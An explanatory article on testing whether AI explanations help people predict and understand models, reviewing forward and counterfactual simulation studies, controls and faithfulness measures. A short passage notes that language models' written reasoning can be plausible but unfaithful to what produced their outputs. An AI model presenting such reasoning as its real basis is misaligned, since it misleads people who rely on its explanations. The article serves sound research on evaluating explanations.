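# Testing with human participants whether explanations help people understand an AI system

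## What it means to test whether someone understands a model

Explainable AI is a branch of machine learning research that produces explanations of what a model does. An explanation is any information a person receives, beyond the input and output, about why or how a model produces its outputs. Researchers in the field commonly claim that this information helps people understand a model better. This claim is about people, so an experimenter can test it by giving participants an explanation and then a task that is hard to do well without understanding the model.

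A bank clerk uses a model that approves or refuses loans. The model refuses an applicant who earns $32,000 a year and missed two payments last year, and a chart next to the decision shows the missed payments as the largest factor. The clerk says "I understand." The clerk then has to predict what the model will do with a second applicant, who also missed two payments but earns $58,000.

The chart doesn't help much here because it covered only one refusal. The second case depends on how much income it takes to make up for two missed payments, which the clerk can only guess. The clerk may have been sincere a minute earlier and still get this wrong. Whether the second applicant would repay the loan doesn't affect the score, since the clerk's job is to predict what the model will decide, even when the model is wrong.

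Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. They value simulatability because it indicates that the person understands why the model produces its outputs. Simulatability comes in degrees, and a prediction test measures it by counting how often a person correctly predicts the model's output. The experimenter ultimately wants to learn about the person's mental model, the internal picture of how the system works that the person uses to make predictions. Nobody can observe that picture directly, so experimenters always have to infer it from what the person does or says.

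### The kinds of explanation people get

The clerk's chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME, one of the best-known methods, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the scores, and they describe the model's behavior only on applications very similar to that one. The scores usually appear as highlighted words for text and as a heat map for images.

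An Anchor explanation is an if-then rule that almost guarantees the output, whatever the rest of the input is. For example, if the applicant missed two or more payments and earns under $40,000, the model refuses the loan. A clerk with this rule can predict the model's output for the applications it covers, but the rule gives no information about the others. Prototypes are typical past cases, so the clerk might see three earlier applicants who resemble this one and whom the model also refused. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed one payment instead of two.

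A language model's own written reasoning is another type of explanation. A chat system assessing the application can write a paragraph about income and missed payments that ends in a refusal, and the clerk then reads that paragraph as the reason for the decision.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and found that feature attributions were the most common type. Much of what researchers know about how people use explanations therefore comes from studies of feature attributions, and it may not hold for explanations written in fluent prose.

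### Faithfulness, plausibility and understanding

An explanation can be accurate, be convincing, and give its reader a correct picture of the model, but it may have one of these qualities and lack another. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse the first two, which they call faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

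Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a second program, trained on justifications written by people, that writes a justification for each of the model's decisions. It learns to produce what a person would find sensible, but its text need not reflect the model's computation. Our loan model might refuse people because of their postcode while the text gives missed payments as the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases such as a judge seeing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and taking the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

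Written reasoning from language models can lead readers to the same mistake. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the problem to training, which it says favors plausible explanations over faithful ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise warns that a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output. Readers cannot tell which explanations are faithful by reading them. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so experimenters who ask people how good an explanation is are measuring plausibility.

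A faithful explanation of a model does not guarantee that the person reading it will understand the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made up both the data and the classifier, so they knew the right explanation. They showed 200 people wavy curves. Each curve contained a short peak (class A) or a short valley (class B) that was hard to tell from the random bumps around it, and came with a heat map to show where it was. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's decision for 20 more curves with the heat map still on screen. In the group whose heat maps marked exactly the right stretch, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 right, while many others scored close to 10, the score expected from guessing.

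The heat map was faithful but arguably incomplete, because it marked a place and left people to work out that a peak there meant one class and a valley meant the other. An ordinary feature attribution leaves its reader the same work. Faithfulness did matter in the experiment. When the researchers shifted the heat map so that only 70% of it covered the right stretch, nobody got more than 15 predictions right. The study cannot measure the explanation effect, which is prediction accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them, all else held equal, because every group had some sort of heat map.

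People can also predict a model's decisions fairly well from an unfaithful explanation. Suppose again that the loan model runs on postcodes and the clerk has read that it runs on income. Since poorer people tend to live in poorer areas, the clerk will predict most decisions correctly, but will be wrong about well-paid applicants from poor areas. A test made up of ordinary applications would hardly show that the explanation was unfaithful.

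### Measured and self-rated understanding

Measured understanding is how well a person performs on a test with right and wrong answers. Self-rated understanding is how well a person says they understand the system. The clerk in the example gave a high self-rating before anyone had tested their understanding.

Baer and colleagues measured both self-rated understanding and prediction accuracy. With fully correct heat maps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works, and average prediction accuracy was 69%. In the two groups with the least correct heat maps, average accuracy was 54% and 53%, barely better than chance, yet 40% and 37% still agreed. Ratings in those two groups had almost no correlation with accuracy, so the participants who agreed were not simply the ones who had worked out the task. In the group with fully correct heat maps, ratings correlated modestly with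 accuracy, mainly among participants who predicted well. This part of the analysis was exploratory and the subgroups were small. If this result holds up, self-ratings are least informative about people who have not understood, the group an experimenter would most like to identify.

Rong and colleagues likewise conclude from the wider literature that explanations tend to raise self-rated understanding but have mixed effects on measured understanding. They advise researchers to collect both measures in the same study.

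### Three levels of evaluation

Most researchers who run a study on explanations describe it in terms from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The paper distinguishes three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, or on part of it. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to do so, and the researcher examines their diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much human-written explanations would have helped the same doctors. This evidence is strong because it comes from the task the system is meant for, but it is expensive to collect, and specialists are hard to recruit.

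Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified version of the task the system is meant for. Lay people can take part, which makes larger samples affordable, and the experimenter can control things like time pressure. The simplified version is called a proxy task, and its value depends on how much of the original task it preserves. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking people to pick the better of two explanations, or giving them one of two simulation tasks. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and works out what would have to change for the model to produce a different, desired output.

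The second task has variants, and in one the experimenter makes the change. The clerk sees the refused application, then the same application with the debt cleared, and predicts the new decision. This variant is called a counterfactual test, and the corresponding test on new inputs is called a forward test. Neither test is specific to counterfactual explanations. A person can take a counterfactual test after reading a LIME chart, an Anchor rule or no explanation at all.

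Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as how few features a model uses or how well a heat map overlaps with the region that matters, and computes a score. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical. In practice, researchers use such scores far more widely, and the heat map experiment gives reason for concern. A drop in correctness from 70% to 55% would look like a serious loss on a computed score, but Baer and colleagues could rule out that it lowered participants' accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points, and participants were already close to guessing at 70% correctness.

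### Choosing the claim first

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the type of evaluation match the claim a researcher makes. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica, a contributor to a Columbia University statistics blog, observes that explanation methods keep becoming popular and then attracting critics who expose their blind spots. Jessica attributes this partly to the field never having settled what an explanation is supposed to do. Researchers planning a study have to decide this, at least for that study, because four common claims need four different measures.

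| Claim | Measure that could support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Users can predict the model | Accuracy on a prediction test, with and without the explanation | Ratings of understanding; a high faithfulness score |
| Users know how the model works | People's account of the model, scored against its actual behavior | Prediction accuracy alone |
| Users like the explanation | Satisfaction ratings; a choice between two explanations | Prediction accuracy |
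| Users decide better with the explanation | Quality or speed of decisions on the real task or a close substitute, with and without the explanation | Prediction accuracy; agreement with the model |

The experiment with the curves is the best reason to keep the first two claims separate, although they look alike. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions with fully correct heat maps, 12 could describe the peaks and valleys that the classifier used. Nine described something else and two reported no pattern. A researcher with only the accuracy scores would have concluded that all 23 knew how the classifier works. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that an abstract shape is hard to put into words, so some of the other 11 may have known more than they could write down. Others may have learned a trick for reading the heat map without forming a correct idea of the rule.

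To score people's accounts of how a model works, a researcher needs a correct account to compare them with, but for most trained models nobody has written out the rule. Rong and colleagues list narrower questions that avoid this problem. Researchers can ask participants which features the model uses, or whether increasing a given feature raises or lowers the output. They can check answers to the second question by running the model.

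Claims that people like an explanation are the easiest to support, and they are reasonable to make, since people probably won't read an explanation they find tiresome. The mistake is to report satisfaction as understanding. Trust is also different from understanding. Researchers often measure trust by how often people go along with the model, but someone who goes along with its wrong decisions trusts it too much, regardless of what they have understood.

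The last row concerns decision tasks, in which people make their own decision with the AI's help and the researcher scores it. The comparison group should see the model's output without the explanation. Otherwise, an improvement may come from the model's advice rather than the explanation. Rong and colleagues cite a study in which showing people the predictions alone helped them, while the explanations made no significant difference.

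An explanation can improve people's decisions without helping them understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to follow the model when it highlighted words and overrule it when it highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. They would have learned to recognize when the model fails, but from highlights unrelated to how it works. A decision task can therefore show that an explanation is useful, but a separate test has to show whether it is faithful or whether anyone understands the model.

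### How often researchers test explanations on people

The most quoted figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase that suggested testing on people, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a study with human participants in 128 of the remaining 237 (54%). Those 128 are 0.7% of all the papers the search found. Suh had expected 30 or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

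I would treat the 0.7% as a floor.

The team read only the papers that the second search returned, and that search looked for a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not match "user study" or "participants", so it would have missed the abstract of the experiment with the curves, which reports a user study with 200 people. Suh and colleagues respond to this sort of concern by saying that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%.

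Other counts suggest that the true share is higher than 0.7% but still low. In *Position*, a paper calling for better user studies, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analyzed 607 explainable AI papers that included a user study, nearly five times as many as the 128. If all 607 belonged among the 18,254, the share would be about 3%. Nauta and colleagues, whose review Suh and colleagues cite, examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated with users. That is probably the better figure to use for papers at those conferences.

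Such a count also includes weak studies. Among the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many relied on questions like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", whose answers can support at most a claim about whether people liked the explanation. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the user studies in their larger set had shortcomings such as no comparison with a baseline. Without a group that saw no explanation, researchers cannot calculate the effect of an explanation.

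## Predicting the model's output on new inputs

In a forward test, a person studies examples of a model's behavior and then predicts its output on inputs they have not seen before. Hase and Bansal ran theirs in four phases:

1. Learning. Participants study 16 inputs, each with the correct answer and the model's output. They get no explanations yet.
2. First prediction round. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they have, and may not look back at the examples.
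3. Learning with explanations. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. Second prediction round. They predict the model's output again for the inputs from the first round.

Participants never see an explanation of an input they have to predict. The explanations therefore help only if participants learn something general from them, such as how heavily the model weighs missed payments, and apply it to other cases.

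The explanation effect is the difference between the two rounds:

explanation effect = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose the bank clerk predicts 16 loan decisions and gets 9 right in the first round (56.25%) and 11 right in the second (68.75%). The explanation effect is 68.75 − 56.25 = 12.5 percentage points. This is a net change, so the clerk may have corrected four wrong predictions and changed two right ones to wrong. With only 16 predictions, each one is worth 6.25 points, and a single clerk's score could easily change this much by luck. Researchers therefore average over many participants.

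### Four controls and the errors they prevent

The formula isolates the effect of the explanations only if the two accuracies are measured under otherwise identical conditions. Hase and Bansal say their tests are the first to combine four controls for this purpose.

Hase and Bansal keep the explained inputs separate from the test inputs because an explanation can reveal the answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation carries this risk because it shows people an explanation of the same input whose output they must predict. For example, a LIME explanation can include the model's predicted probability, and a participant who reads "94% refuse" can predict a refusal without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs that had been explained to them.

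The first prediction round provides a baseline without explanations. In the forward tests, participants predicted about 70% of outputs correctly in that round, well above the 50% expected from guessing. They did this using what they had learned from examples without explanations or what they already knew. A researcher who ran only the half of the study with explanations would have seen a similar score and might have attributed all of it to the explanations.

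Balancing the test inputs between the model's correct and wrong outputs keeps participants from scoring well just by knowing the true answers. For example, a loan officer who can always tell which applicants will repay, but knows nothing about the model, can predict that it will always give the true answer. If the model is 80% accurate, the officer will score 80% on ordinary applications. Hase and Bansal's neural networks were 81% and 83% accurate, so their participants could have scored about as well in the same way. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose test inputs so that the equivalents of correct approvals, wrong approvals, correct refusals and wrong refusals were equally common. On 16 such inputs, the officer would predict 8 outputs correctly, or 50%.

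Subtracting the baseline corrects for the officer, who scores 80% in both rounds, but not for participants who learn about the task from the explanations. Suppose the explanations raise a participant's ability to spot the true answer from 60% to 90% and reveal nothing about the model's mistakes. With an 80% accurate model and two possible outputs, the participant's agreement with the model rises from 56% to 74%, assuming that participant and model make their mistakes independently.[^1] That would look like an explanation effect of 18 points, whereas on balanced inputs the effect would be zero. The drawback of balancing is that the model errs on half the test, far more often than in normal use, so the score no longer estimates how well people would predict the model day to day.

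The fourth control is that participants have to answer every item. Otherwise, the test would favor explanations that are precise but cover few inputs. An Anchor rule, for example, might cover 4 of 16 applications and predict the model's output on those with near certainty. If the clerk may skip the rest, the score is 4 out of 4. If the clerk has to guess on the other 12, the expected score is 10 out of 16, or 62.5%, which is a fairer measure of how much of the model's behavior the rule explains.

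Researchers still run tests without some of these controls. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 texts from each of two datasets on their own. They then saw one method's explanation of each text and predicted the model's output for that same text. The explanation charted how much each concept contributed to the comparison between classes, so participants could probably work out the model's output by seeing which class scored higher. The researchers also chose texts on which the models were 80% to 90% accurate, so the true label was a good guess for the model's output.

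### What 32 students could predict

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They used two datasets. One contained excerpts from film reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative. The other was a table of personal details, which the model used to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

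Each student learned one of five explanation methods on one dataset, and ten came back for a second combination of method and dataset. The methods were LIME, Anchor, Prototype, Decision Boundary, which showed a series of small edits to an input that eventually reversed the model's output, and Composite, which combined the other four. After exclusions, the study had 39 tests and 2,166 responses, 1,103 from forward tests and 1,063 from counterfactual tests.

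The table shows the change in participants' accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points. The same responses appear twice, grouped once by dataset and once by test. The two statistically significant changes are in bold.

| Method | Film reviews, both tests | Income data, both tests | Forward test, both datasets | Counterfactual test, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
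| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

No method clearly helped on the forward test. Hase and Bansal write that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual predictions on tabular data, but the 11.25-point gain is for the two tests combined, so it can't show that LIME helped with each.

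The estimates are also rough. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain on the income data runs from about 2 to 20 points, and with 20 comparisons in the table, one result this clear could easily be due to chance. For Composite on film reviews, the interval runs from about −7 to +15 points, so the method could produce a useful gain or do some harm. Hase and Bansal urge caution for the same reason. Their results are stronger evidence that large, dependable gains are rare than that any particular method fails.

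Having to rely on memory may have lowered the forward scores. Some students said that during the prediction rounds they found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples. In the counterfactual test, students saw the explanation next to the input, and Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype explanations may help only when shown this way.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME and Composite got the highest ratings on both datasets. On the income data, students gave Composite an average of 5.10, although it raised their accuracy by only a third of a percentage point.

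Hase and Bansal used the second round of the counterfactual test to check whether participants predicted the model's output more accurately when they rated an explanation higher. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. On the income data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. So they detected no relationship, but they don't claim that none exists. Their data can't rule out an increase of 5 points per rating step, which would add up to about 20 points between a rating of 2 and a rating of 6.

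### Whether practice could produce the gains

In the second round of Hase and Bansal's forward test, students' predictions could improve for reasons other than the explanations. Students also reread the 16 examples between the two rounds, and by the second round they had already seen every test input once and spent longer on the task. The design therefore doesn't support Hase and Bansal's claim that any improvement is "attributable only to the addition of explanations."

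*Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) describes the general problem with putting the same people through every condition. They may do better the second time because the format is familiar (a practice effect), or worse because they are tired.

Hase and Bansal address a related worry, regression to the mean. People who score unluckily low in the first round tend to score higher in the second whatever happens in between. But the largest gains came from groups whose first-round scores were above average or, in one case, about a point below it, so bad luck in that round is unlikely to explain them.

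Their table also allows a rough check on practice, which should affect all five groups. On the forward test, the five changes average 0.2 points, so practice probably added little there, unless the explanations did harm that cancelled it out. On the counterfactual test, all five groups improved, by an average of 6.1 points. All five methods may have helped somewhat, or students may simply have been better at the second attempt. If practice explains the average gain, only about 3.5 of Prototype's 9.53 points would be due to prototypes. LIME's result on the income data is a little more secure, since the average change there was 4.7 points.

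A control group would settle the matter. Its members go through the same four phases, but in the third they see the 16 examples again without explanations. They should also spend as long on them as the explanation group does, because explanations take time to read and extra time with the examples might help by itself. The researcher then subtracts one improvement from the other:

adjusted effect = improvement of the explanation group − improvement of the control group

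If the clerks with explanations improve from 9 to 11 correct out of 16 and the clerks in the control group improve from 9 to 10, the improvements are 12.5 and 6.25 percentage points. Subtracting the second from the first gives an adjusted effect of 6.25 points, half the explanation group's improvement.

Studies usually handle order effects by randomizing the order, so that half the participants get the explanations first. That works only if carryover from one condition to the next cancels out, which seems unlikely here. Someone who learns from the explanations that missed payments affect the model's output will still know it in the round without explanations, whereas someone who starts without them has no such knowledge to carry over.

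### Separate groups and image models

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticize Hase and Bansal's fixed order for this reason in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In their own study, they assigned each participant to only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and analyzed data from 723 after screening, about 30 per condition for each of three image tasks.

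In each of three short sessions, participants studied 5 images with the model's output and then predicted its output for 7 new images. Six groups also saw heat maps on the study images, with a different feature attribution method used for each group. A baseline group saw no heat maps. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out visually in an image, regardless of the model. This control matters because a colorful overlay might make people pay more attention, and researchers could mistake the resulting gain for an effect of the information in the heat maps.

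The test images had no heat maps, so a map could not reveal the answer. Participants could still look at the 5 study images during the test, which eased the memory problem Hase and Bansal's students had complained about.

Participants had something different to discover in each of the three tasks. In the first, a model told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a model sorted leaves into two botanical families that lay people don't know and can't tell apart by shape. The third tested whether people could learn when a model would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. The model had misclassified half of the images in the dog and fox tasks, while for the leaves Colin and colleagues relied on participants not knowing botany.

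The table shows prediction accuracy averaged over the three sessions. Bold marks methods that did significantly better than no heat map.

| Heat map on the study images | Husky or wolf | Leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the model (control) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | **83.4%** | 58.7% |
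| SmoothGrad | **74.0%** | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5%** | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | **74.9%** | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |

Grad-CAM's explanation effect on huskies and wolves was 21 points, far larger than any effect Hase and Bansal found. The task may be close to ideal for a heat map, because a person who notices that the model relies on the snow knows nearly everything needed to predict its output. No method helped on the foxes.

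The ranking also changed between tasks. Saliency was the least useful method for the dogs and among the best for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckled maps obscure a large feature like a snowy background but work well for fine ones like a leaf's veins and edges. If that's right, testing a method on one task reveals little about how well it will work on another.

Colin and colleagues report a Utility score, which divides accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them. Grad-CAM's score on the dog task is 1.34. Ratios can mislead a reader who compares tasks, because a 10-point rise from 50% to 60% and a 15-point rise from 75% to 90% both give 1.2. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak, because the control group was 3 to 4 points below the baseline on two tasks and slightly above it on the leaf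 task.

The baseline group gives some idea of how much people learn without explanations. On the leaves, its accuracy rose from 70.1% in the first session to 78.6% in the third. Each session included 5 new examples, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain. Without a comparison group, the same gain would have looked like evidence that a heat map helped. On the foxes, the baseline group did not improve between the first session and the third.

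Colin and colleagues argue that because each method has its own group of participants, later researchers can test a new method separately and still compare it with the old ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reused the design to test explanations based on visual concepts, with 84 participants on the dogs and 87 on the leaves. But comparing a new group with a baseline group from years earlier is risky, because participants aren't randomly assigned between the two and the pool of crowdworkers may have changed.

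### Faithfulness scores and what people learn

Colin and colleagues also checked whether Deletion, a common automatic faithfulness score, would have predicted which heat maps helped people. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heat map ranks as most important, and records how far the model's score for its chosen class falls. A steep fall counts as a sign of faithfulness.

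The faithfulness scores did not show which methods were useful. If anything, methods with better scores were slightly less useful, and some of the least useful methods on the dogs and leaves had some of the best Deletion scores. The scores also did not explain the failure on the foxes, where the heat maps scored about as well as elsewhere.

The heat maps helped less when the two classes looked more alike inside the highlighted regions. A heat map can draw someone's attention to a fox's ears, but they still have to work out what about the ears matters. This explanation is plausible and fits the experiment with the curves. But it is based on six methods and three tasks, and the fox task could differ from the others in ways nobody measured.

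Faithfulness may still make a difference to people. The six methods' maps differ in clutter as well as faithfulness, and clutter could hide the benefit of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the look of the heat maps constant and changing only how correct they were. Theirs is probably the most carefully controlled forward test of the past two years. They registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan in advance, and randomly assigned participants to four levels of correctness.

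Participants predicted the model's output correctly 62.5% of the time with heat maps that were 85% correct, compared with 69% with fully correct ones. The interval for that difference runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small loss of correctness affects accuracy. Accuracy fell by another 8 points, a statistically significant drop, when correctness went from 85% to 70%.

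Deletion scores may therefore fail to predict usefulness because they measure faithfulness poorly, because the methods all lie within a range where differences don't matter to people, or because other features of the maps outweigh those differences. Baer and colleagues can't tell which of these is true, because they set correctness by hand and did not use a score like Deletion.

In the group with fully correct heat maps, average accuracy was reliably above chance by the seventh of the 20 practice rounds, while in the other groups it never was during practice. People who were going to learn the task seem to have started early, so a longer practice phase might not have helped the rest. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the heat map, not the curve underneath. They may have needed better instructions on how to read the map more than they needed a more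 correct one.

The study had no comparison group without heat maps, so it is unclear whether the 70% correct maps gave people no useful information or distracted them from a pattern they might otherwise have noticed.

### Explanations that stay on screen

Baer and colleagues left the heat map visible during the test, which Hase and Bansal's first control seems to rule out. They could do this because the location the heat map marked was unrelated to the class. For most explanations, researchers have to decide whether to show them during the test, and that choice affects what the score means.

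*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared rules and weights directly. Its 340 participants predicted a neural network's output for 40 wines or 40 mushrooms and got feedback after each one. Some participants had a small decision tree to follow (Rules), some had a number to multiply each attribute by (Weights), and some had a mixture of the two. These explanations described the whole model rather than a single output. Each participant could see the explanation on some trials but not on others.

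Participants predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs correctly with the tree visible and 63.9% with it hidden. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. The researchers had chosen inputs on which the tree agreed with the model 90% of the time, so a person who followed the branches without error would have scored 90% without understanding the model. The scores with the tree visible therefore mainly show that people can follow a tree, while the scores with it hidden are closer to a measure of what they had learned from it.

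Hiding the explanation made no significant difference for the Weights group. Bin Rawshan and colleagues take this to mean that weights are easier to absorb than rules. Their wine data support this interpretation: with explanations hidden, the Weights group scored 72.3% and the Rules group 63.9%. But on the mushroom data, the Weights group scored only 65.6% even when they could see the weights. They may have absorbed the weights, but they may just as well have ignored them and learned from the feedback.

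The study had no group that never saw an explanation, so we can't know how much people learn from feedback alone. The 63.9% that participants scored without the tree may reflect what they remembered from it, or it may be what anyone would score after seeing a few dozen wines or mushrooms. The results also apply only to people who already understand such displays, since the researchers excluded about 300 others who failed the comprehension questions.

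[^1]: Before the explanations, the participant and the model are both right on 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of inputs and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, for a total of 56%. After the explanations, the figures are 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, for a total of 74%.

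## Predicting what the model does when the input changes

A person can score well on a forward test without knowing which parts of the input affect the model's output. The bank clerk may have noticed that refused applicants tend to have missed payments, low incomes and large debts, and may predict a refusal whenever an application looks weak overall. That general impression helps little in a counterfactual test, where the clerk has to predict whether the model will still refuse the same application once the experimenter clears the debt. To predict that, the clerk has to know whether the refusal depended on the debt.

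Hase and Bansal, who knew of no earlier study that had measured this for machine learning models, ran the test in two rounds:

1. First round. Participants see 32 inputs (16 if they are short of time), each with the correct answer, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predict the model's output for each altered version.
2. Second round. They see the same items again, now with an explanation of the model's output for the original input, and predict again.

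The explanation effect is the difference between the two rounds, as in the forward test. A counterfactual test differs from a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input and gives its result. In the test, the experimenter changes the input and the participant has to predict the result.

Participants can see the explanation while they make their predictions, so they have less to remember than in a forward test, but this test needs the same kind of control group.

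People may score lower on a counterfactual test than on a prediction test because the task is harder, not because the explanation is worse. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) describes an earlier study in which people were slower and less accurate at judging whether a changed input would change a system's recommendation than at predicting the recommendation from the input.

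### An explanation that helped and one that failed

One film review in Hase and Bansal's study read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The altered version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." The model classified both as positive. Participants given LIME or Prototype explanations got 3 of 6 predictions right before seeing the explanations and 5 of 6 afterwards.

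The LIME chart showed "funny" and "moment" as positive words. Their scores added up to 1.04 with the baseline, which is the score LIME starts from before it counts any words. "Sucks" scored only −0.23. The altered review kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with a word of similar meaning, so a reader could work out that the model would still classify the review as positive. The Prototype explanation showed a review that called another film acceptable but not great, and marked "but" and "funny" as important. The altered review still contained both words.

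The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," as negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions by participants were correct after they saw the explanations, and no method improved on its first-round accuracy.

Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations will have to distinguish sufficient from necessary factors. A factor is sufficient if it guarantees the output whatever else changes, and necessary if the output would be different without it. A participant who knows that "funny moment" is enough to make the model's output positive can predict that swapping the review's other words won't change it. To predict that the output will turn negative, the participant has to know that the edit removed something necessary for the positive output.

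For the bittersweet film, the Anchor rule was the single word "bittersweet". The word was nearly a sufficient condition for a positive output, since the model would classify almost all similar reviews containing it as positive. Once the alteration removed the word, the rule no longer applied, so it gave no information about the new output. A participant who misread the rule as a necessary condition would have correctly predicted a negative output, but only by accident.

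A participant who added up the numbers in the LIME chart would have wrongly expected the review to stay positive. The chart started from a baseline of 0.91 and gave five words scores smaller than 0.04 in either direction. Three of those were the words that changed, so removing all three could lower the total by no more than 0.12. The chart scored only words in the original review, so it had no score for "devoid".

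The Decision Boundary explanation showed another edit that did turn the review negative: "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." Participants could not tell which of the three new words mattered, or whether "teary" would have the same effect as "sappy". The Prototype explanation showed a review of a different film and marked no words as important.

With so few responses, the rise from 3 to 5 correct could easily be luck. The explanations helped only when the output stayed the same, and this pattern would also appear if reading an explanation made people more inclined to answer "same as before". Researchers can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for alterations that keep the output and alterations that change it.

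### Choosing the alterations

If only 10% of the alterations flip the output, a participant who always answers "same as before" scores 90%. Explanations can then raise that score by at most 10 points, which is called a ceiling effect. Hase and Bansal gave every alteration a 50% chance of keeping the original output, so that this strategy would score about 50%. They also used a screening test to check that participants understood these odds.

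The researchers generated 10,000 slightly altered versions of each input, ran the model on them, and picked one at random from those that produced the output they needed. For the income data, they changed one to three details to random values. For the film reviews, they replaced words with others that occur in similar contexts, changing no more than five words where possible.

Hase and Bansal admit that many of their altered texts use wording that no real review would. They keep these texts because the model has to produce some output for them, and they want to test all of its possible behavior. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know how well people understand the model in general. But a participant may mispredict the model's output for "vibrant with devoid events" simply because the phrase makes no sense. A bank that wants its clerks to tell applicants what would happen if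 they paid off a debt should test changes that applicants could make.

Researchers also have to decide how closely the alterations should relate to the explanation. If the explanation is about missed payments and the alteration changes the applicant's phone number, the explanation barely helps the clerk predict the model's decision. If the explanation is that the model would have approved the loan with one missed payment, and the altered application has one missed payment, the clerk only has to repeat the explanation. Useful alterations lie between these extremes, such as a change from two missed payments to three.

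Testing people on random changes to an input measures how much an explanation helps them predict the model's behavior on similar inputs. Changes written to suit a particular explanation test only whether its implications are true of the model. They also make it harder to compare methods, because each explanation gets its own test. Hase and Bansal instead gave the same items to everyone who worked on the same dataset.

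### Generality and precision of a language model's explanations

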